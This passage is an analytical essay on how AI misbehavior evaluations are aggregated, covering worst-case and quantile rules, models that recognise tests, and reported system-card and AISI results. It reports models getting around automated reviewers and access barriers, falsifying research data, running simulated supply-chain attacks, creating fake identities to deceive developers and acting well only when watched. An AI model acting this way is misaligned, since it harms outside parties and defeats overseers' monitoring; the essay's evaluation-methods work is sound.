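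Worst-case reasoning can also help with a large number of unlikely problems. The post's example is a terrorist who joins the team labeling an AI's training data. The author doesn't consider this very likely but thinks there may be 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be almost 10 percent. But this argument depends on how probable the scenarios are, so it supports estimating those probabilities carefully as much as it supports assuming the worst.

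The main argument against worst-case reasoning is that it often sets a standard nobody can meet. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* cites the no free lunch theorem, under which no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Any method that works well on some problems must do badly on others, so a guarantee covering every possible problem is usually impossible. The commenter also expected that the techniques of the time could not make language models fully robust, and that making them resist even a fairly limited adversary would reduce their accuracy on ordinary tests.

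Minimizing the worst case can produce a model that is unacceptable for other reasons. For example, a model that refuses every request would do well on the worst-context value for harmful help, but nobody would want to use it.

One reply in the same discussion is to aim for low regret in the worst case. Regret is how much worse a model does than the best available alternative. Suppose a forged document is so convincing that even the best model would act on it 5 percent of the time. A model that matches this rate has zero regret in that context, while one that acts on the document 30 percent of the time has a regret of 0.25. This standard doesn't require the impossible, but someone has to estimate what the best model could achieve. Regret is also a better measure of blame than of danger, because a 5 percent chance of catastrophe may be unacceptable even if nobody could have done better.

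Evaluators can also assume the worst about only one part of the context. For an agent that reads web pages, they might let an attacker choose the page but draw the user's request from ordinary use. For each request, they would find the highest p(c) over the pages, then average these values over the requests. This is a two-step rule like those in the previous section, with pages in place of wordings. It suits cases where attackers control what the agent reads but not what its user asks for.

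Another reply is to require only that the model avoid irreversible harm in every context, even if it doesn't always do the right thing. An agent that asks for permission before deleting anything will sometimes ask unnecessarily, but it leaves a wide margin of safety. The hope is that leaving such a margin is not much harder than doing the task, and that training can distinguish models that leave one from models that don't. Neither is certain, especially for agents that have to act quickly without asking anyone.

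A quantile is a compromise between the two positions. Another commenter notes that engineers who run online services already use one, percentile latency, the response time that only a small share of requests exceed. They can ignore the slowest requests because each delays only one user. Similarly, a model's evaluators can ignore the contexts above the quantile if one failure does little harm and nobody is searching for those contexts. Otherwise, those contexts may contain most of the danger.

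### Models that recognize tests

All these rules assume that p(c) in the test set resembles p(c) in use. That assumption fails if a model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. ARC calls a system deceptively aligned if it pretends to be benign during training so that it can cause harm later.

Suppose such a model never misbehaves in contexts that look like tests and misbehaves half the time in all others. If every context in an evaluation looks like a test, the mean, the maximum, every quantile and every tail average will be zero. Testing more contexts of the same kind or using a stricter rule won't change that. The evaluation needs contexts that resemble real use so closely that the model can't tell the difference.

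The model can respond only to its context, so if a test context is identical to a real one, p(c) is the same in both, whatever the model's goals. An evaluator therefore has to include contexts that could equally well have come from real use, but doesn't have to make the model believe anything in particular.

How much recognition distorts a test depends on how often the model mistakes tests for real use. Let f be the share of real contexts that it takes for tests, and g the share of test contexts that it takes for real use. If it misbehaves with probability q when it thinks a context is real and never otherwise, its rates are:

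- in real use: (1 − f) · q
- in the test: g · q

In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recognized nearly all conventional test samples but mistook only about one in 20 real or replayed conversations for tests. If a deceptive model had the same ability and behaved well whenever it thought it was being tested, conventional tests would understate its misbehavior rate by a factor of at least 86, while replayed conversations would give almost the correct rate. These results are not evidence that GPT-5.2 behaves this way.

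One objection is that a model could behave well in tests without recognizing them, by waiting for something that no test contains. In a well-known thought experiment, a model misbehaves only after it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Nobody is known to have found these factors, so evaluators and adversarial training can't produce a context that contains them. Replaying past conversations won't help, because none of them contains the factors.

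A possible response is to test on a distribution wide enough to include every context that could occur in use, even if each has only a tiny weight. If the test distribution gives every context at least a fraction ε of its weight in real use, then

mean rate in real use ≤ (mean rate in the test) / ε

With ε = 0.000001, a developer who wants to rule out a real rate above 1 percent has to show that the test rate is below 1 in 100 million. Random sampling would need 300 million clean responses. For long contexts, ε would be far smaller because there are so many possible texts. The inequality is therefore useful only with methods that can estimate very small probabilities without finding an example of the misbehavior, and those methods are at an early stage.

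Replaying real use is more practical, but it works best for ordinary conversations. An agent's context includes the results of its actions, which the evaluator has to simulate, and small errors in a simulated file system or bank account could reveal the test. Contexts where a deceptive model would gain most from misbehaving, such as unsupervised access to an important system, are also likely to be rare in past records. Evaluators can write such scenarios, but a convenient opportunity to cause a catastrophe might make the model suspect a test.

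## What published evaluations report and how they reach a verdict

Developers and testing institutes often publish results for a new model without saying how they aggregated them. Many of the figures are mean rates over scenarios written to provoke misbehavior, and the verdict comes from comparing the model with an earlier one. This comparison can show that a model has improved, but not that it has improved enough.

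### GPT-6 Astra compared with an earlier model

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol when it released the model on September 3, 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) supports this verdict with a new suite of alignment tests and a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The figures are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

OpenAI replayed past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, much as it had replayed ChatGPT conversations. Sol and Astra each wrote a new last turn, while a language model simulated the tools. A monitor then rated each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, for mean rates of 0.135 and 0.063 percent.

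The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's reduction runs from about 30 to 69 percent if the flags are independent. A greater worry is that the monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehavior, since it judges the model's written reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra were only 47 percent of its rate for Sol, the two models' true rates of misbehavior would be equal. A gap that large seems unlikely at level 3, because OpenAI's tests suggest that actions alone would reveal many kinds of severe misbehavior.

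The alignment suite uses contexts that provoke particular failures. In one test, an automated reviewer has just blocked the model's action, and any attempt to get around the block counts as a failure. In another, the model works on extremely hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking a planted service outside its task. A third gives an agent access to a message board that encourages it to do something improper, such as disclosing private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to bring out the behavior. If it tested those revisions on Sol, part of Astra's advantage comes from the choice of scenario.

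Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether Astra and Sol would falsify data in a simulated research task. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But Apollo declined to treat low rates like Astra's as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo had only three days for testing, and 41 to 51 percent of Astra's samples mentioned being evaluated, depending on how much reasoning the model could do.

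The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite order for supply-chain attacks, in which a model plants malicious code in software that other people use. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the model seemed to have internet access by accident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were off during the test.

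| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around an automated reviewer | 5% | 0 |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted service outside the task | 55.4% | 0 |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0 |
| Falsifying research data | 36% | 0.17% |
| Causing unintended outcomes in office software | 8.0% | 3.0% |
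| Level 3 misbehavior in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completing a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The unweighted average of these eight rates is about 28 percent for Sol and 6 percent for Astra, and the highest rates are 64 percent and 29.2 percent, respectively. OpenAI's verdict therefore holds under both the mean and the maximum. But Sol's highest rate comes from a test of mostly low-stakes situations, while Astra's comes from attacks that would harm outsiders. Weighting each failure by its harm could reverse the ranking.

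The office figures also depend on the context. They come from runs in which the model had a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation, as it does by default for users. Without the policy, the rates were 18.8 percent for Sol and 3.4 percent for Astra, so Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's, compared with 2.7 times with the policy.

### What the supply-chain figure supports

Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model could have a higher rate without being more inclined to attack. But AISI also found more unsanctioned attack activity of other kinds from Astra, such as creating fake identities to deceive developers, so skill alone is unlikely to explain the higher rate.

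The instructions made a large difference. In results that OpenAI published with the card, AISI saw this behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12.0 percent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The odds were about 34 times lower in the second case.

The 12.0 percent figure is also well below 29.2 percent, although both come from AISI and concern the same kind of attack. The scenario, the model version or the definition of an attack may have differed. If the limit were 20 percent, Astra would pass based on the 12.0 percent figure but fail based on the 29.2 percent figure.

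The definition of an attack also matters because Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes took as approval. A judge who accepted that reply as permission would count fewer of the attacks as misbehavior.

AISI concluded that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact attack rate. It would be in doubt only if Astra attacked because it had noticed that the environment was simulated, a possibility AISI names as the test's main limitation.

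### Counting runs and counting actions

The rate of misbehavior in an earlier incident depends on what is counted. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July with seven models and open internet access. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

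| | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 6 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 (8%) | 16 |

The share of runs estimates the chance that a run goes wrong, while the number of actions is more useful if each action does separate harm. The overall figure of 8 percent does not describe any of the models, and it would have been 13 percent without the five models that did nothing wrong.

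Neither count describes the incident well. AISI explains that the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into an open-source project, and were not separate incidents. Later agents found and used accounts and files that this agent had left behind. The runs were not independent, so the usual 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos 5's 9 runs in 43, about 10 to 36 percent, is probably too narrow.

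AISI concludes that the behavior was possible, sustained and new, but says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is elsewhere. One well-documented run is enough to support that verdict.

### Verdicts in words

Anthropic's system cards summarize a model's alignment risk in a phrase. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 calls the risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low risk, and reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties.

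Risk can rise without leaving its verbal level, as it did with Sonnet 5, so evaluators can miss gradual change if they look only at the level. If each of five successive models were 30 percent riskier than the one before, the fifth would be 3.7 times as risky as the model that preceded all five. Each comparison with the latest predecessor would still look reassuring, but evaluators could see the drift by comparing each model with a fixed limit.

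Readers also need to know what the risk levels mean. In June, Anthropic (2026) fixed an inconsistency in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, by changing "low" risk in the summary to "very low" to match the body. Unless each level stands for a stated range of rates or expected harm, outsiders can't work out from the test results which level is right.

The July incident doesn't contradict Anthropic's verdict, even though Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21 percent of runs. To estimate risk from that rate, an evaluator also has to account for how often such contexts arise, how much harm follows and which safeguards are active. AISI had turned some safeguards off.

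### Limits set in advance

OpenAI sets a limit for dangerous abilities in advance. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets this definition. Its rules required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities only to a group of testers at first.

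If a limit concerns what a model can do, it makes sense to judge the model by its best result, because a model that succeeds under favorable conditions has the ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test in which AISI told agents to take control of a well-defended simulated network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successes are strong evidence of ability, even though a configuration error made the task easier. They don't show whether the models would attack a network unprompted, because AISI assigned the goal.

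For alignment, OpenAI mentions tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, but the alignment chapter of the card gives no rate at which Astra would have failed. Anyone who sets such a limit after seeing the results can choose the verdict. For example, with a limit of 0.1 percent for level 3 flags in the coding simulation, Astra would have passed and Sol would have failed. Both would have failed at 0.05 percent and passed at 0.2 percent.

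The lack of a published limit also makes OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra hard to interpret. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an article on the Italian news site Punto Informatico, links the decision to a concern that current protections may not be enough for future models, but this seems to be the site's own interpretation. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra knowing about the 60 attacks in AISI's 499 runs. Without a rate for each model and a common limit, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 behaved worse or OpenAI had become stricter.

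### Reporting two rules side by side

An evaluator can publish results under two rules instead of relying on one, as OpenAI does for attacks on Astra. In one test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. In another, from the security company Gray Swan, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0 percent for Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra.

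The success rate per attack fell by a factor of 18 in the first test, while the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell by a factor of 3 in the second. The tests used different attacks, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who saw only the first result would probably overestimate how well Astra withstands a persistent attacker.

A 2025 contest produced three very different figures from one set of attacks. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and that more than 62,000 of them, or about 3.4 percent, succeeded. The article also reports an average success rate of 12.7 percent and at least one failure by every model in every category. The 12.7 percent may be an average over scenarios, which would exceed 3.4 percent if participants made most of their attempts in the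 scenarios where attacks succeeded least often.

Every model in the contest would fail a rule that allows no successful attacks, but attack success rates differ between models, and the article names Anthropic's Claude models as the most robust. When two rules give different verdicts, someone has to decide which one to use, ideally before the test.

### Publishing the whole curve

An evaluator could instead publish the share of contexts above every level of p(c). Plotted against the level, these weighted shares form a curve. For the three imaginary models, four points on this curve are:

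| Share of contexts with p(c) above | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Model C | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Readers can get all three measures from the full curve. The mean rate is the area under the curve, and the tail quantile is the point where the curve first falls to δ or below. If every allowed context has some weight, the worst-context value is the point where the curve reaches zero. The curve does not show which contexts belong to the same request, so applying a two-step rule still requires the underlying data.

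The evaluator can also set limits at several points. For example, a model's misbehavior probability might be allowed to exceed 0.01 in at most 1 percent of contexts and 0.1 in at most 0.01 percent. Models A and C pass, while B fails the second limit. A passes even though its mean rate is the highest, so an evaluator worried about frequent small failures would add a limit at a misbehavior probability below 0.01.

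The main obstacle is that there are too few samples per task. OpenAI's coding simulation used one response per task, so Astra's 34 flags could come from 34 tasks in which it always misbehaves, or from a 0.063 percent chance of misbehaving in every task. The mean is the same in both cases, but the distribution of misbehavior across tasks is very different.

Resampling only the flagged tasks would help to separate them. With 100 new responses in each of the 34 tasks, the evaluator would expect about 2 flags if the probability is the same everywhere and 3,400 if Astra always misbehaves in those tasks. A task is more likely to receive a flag in the first round if its p(c) is high, so the expected rate in the second round is

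(average of p(c)²) / (average of p(c))

For rare misbehavior, this rate nearly equals the correlation between copies' failures, which is high for model B and low for models A and C. A few thousand extra responses could therefore show whether a model's failures are likely to come in batches, but not the full curve.

### Fitting an underlying trait

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead explain a model's behavior in many contexts by its position, θ, on a scale that runs, for example, from very risk-seeking to very risk-averse. Each task has an ideal band, the range of θ in which a model is likely to succeed.

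Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless model might choose the 1 percent chance of $500, while an overly cautious one might take the certain $10. The researchers set the ideal range for this task at −3 to 1, on a scale where higher values mean more risk aversion.

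For a band from L to U, the probability of success is

P = A · σ(a · (θ − L)) · σ(a · (U − θ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a controls how sharply success falls off at the edges, and A is a scaling factor. The first σ is small if θ is too low for the task, and the second is small if θ is too high. The researchers adjust a and A so that P is exactly 1 in the middle of the band and about 0.5 at its edges. In the example, with their basic setting of a = 1 before adjustment, P is 1 at θ = −1, about 0.90 at 0, 0.54 at 1 and 0.17 at 2.

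GPT-4.1 assigned a band to each of about 250 multiple-choice questions per trait, using written descriptions of seven levels from −3 to +3. The estimate of θ was the value that best explained which questions a model got right. The four traits were risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge.

System prompts that asked for more or less of a trait usually moved θ in the expected direction, with correlations of at least 0.9 in most cases. This suggests the method measures something real, but it also means θ depends on the context, so a safety verdict based on θ under one system prompt may not hold under another.

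#### Predicting success on other tasks

The researchers also checked whether these traits help predict success on tasks outside the original questions. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict which items the model would get right, first from 18 ratings of the abilities an item requires, and then with ratings of the traits added. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one it got wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing.

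Adding the trait about answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUROC by about 0.02 (for example, from 0.67 to 0.69) on 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer. The next test used six existing benchmarks that were not designed to measure these traits. When the classifier had seen other items from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen, the gain was 0.019, and 10 of 12 models improved.

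These gains are small, though the second is statistically significant and concerns the more useful kind of prediction. As the paper describes the method, the classifier received ratings of the tasks but not the model's estimated θ. The test therefore supports the ratings more directly than it supports the claim that θ carries over from one set of tasks to another.

#### A larger set of traits

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 28 traits, including need for power, altruism and Machiavellianism. It provides 8,376 questions set in high-risk fields such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each question is meant to separate two neighboring levels of a trait, such as +1 and +2.

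A second language model judged each question's band without seeing the intended one. Its answer matched the intended band at both ends in 30.5 percent of cases and was within one level at both ends in 83.2 percent. An error of one level matters because a question meant to separate +1 from +2 would count as separating +2 from +3, or 0 from +1. Romero and colleagues used this comparison only to check the questions and did not estimate θ for any AI system.

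#### What a safety verdict would need

The published tests predict correct answers, so a safety version would have to count avoiding misbehavior as success. It would also need evidence that θ, estimated from mild and common choices, predicts rare and serious ones. Multiple-choice questions are also a weak substitute for observing an agent's actions.

The formula would have to change too. Because P is exactly 1 in the middle of a band, a model there has a predicted failure rate of zero, however little it has been tested. A band with only one edge avoids this, but estimates of rare failures then depend on the assumed slope, a. If θ is d units inside the edge, the predicted failure rate is 1/(1 + e^(a·d)). To get below one in a million, d must be at least about 13.8 when a = 1, but only about 4.6 when a = 3. A few hundred questions can't establish the slope that far from the edge.

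An evaluator with an accurate θ and the band for each context could predict p(c), but would still have to choose an aggregation rule. This would help when people start using a model differently, because the evaluator could rate the new contexts and recalculate the result without sampling the model again, as long as θ had stayed the same.
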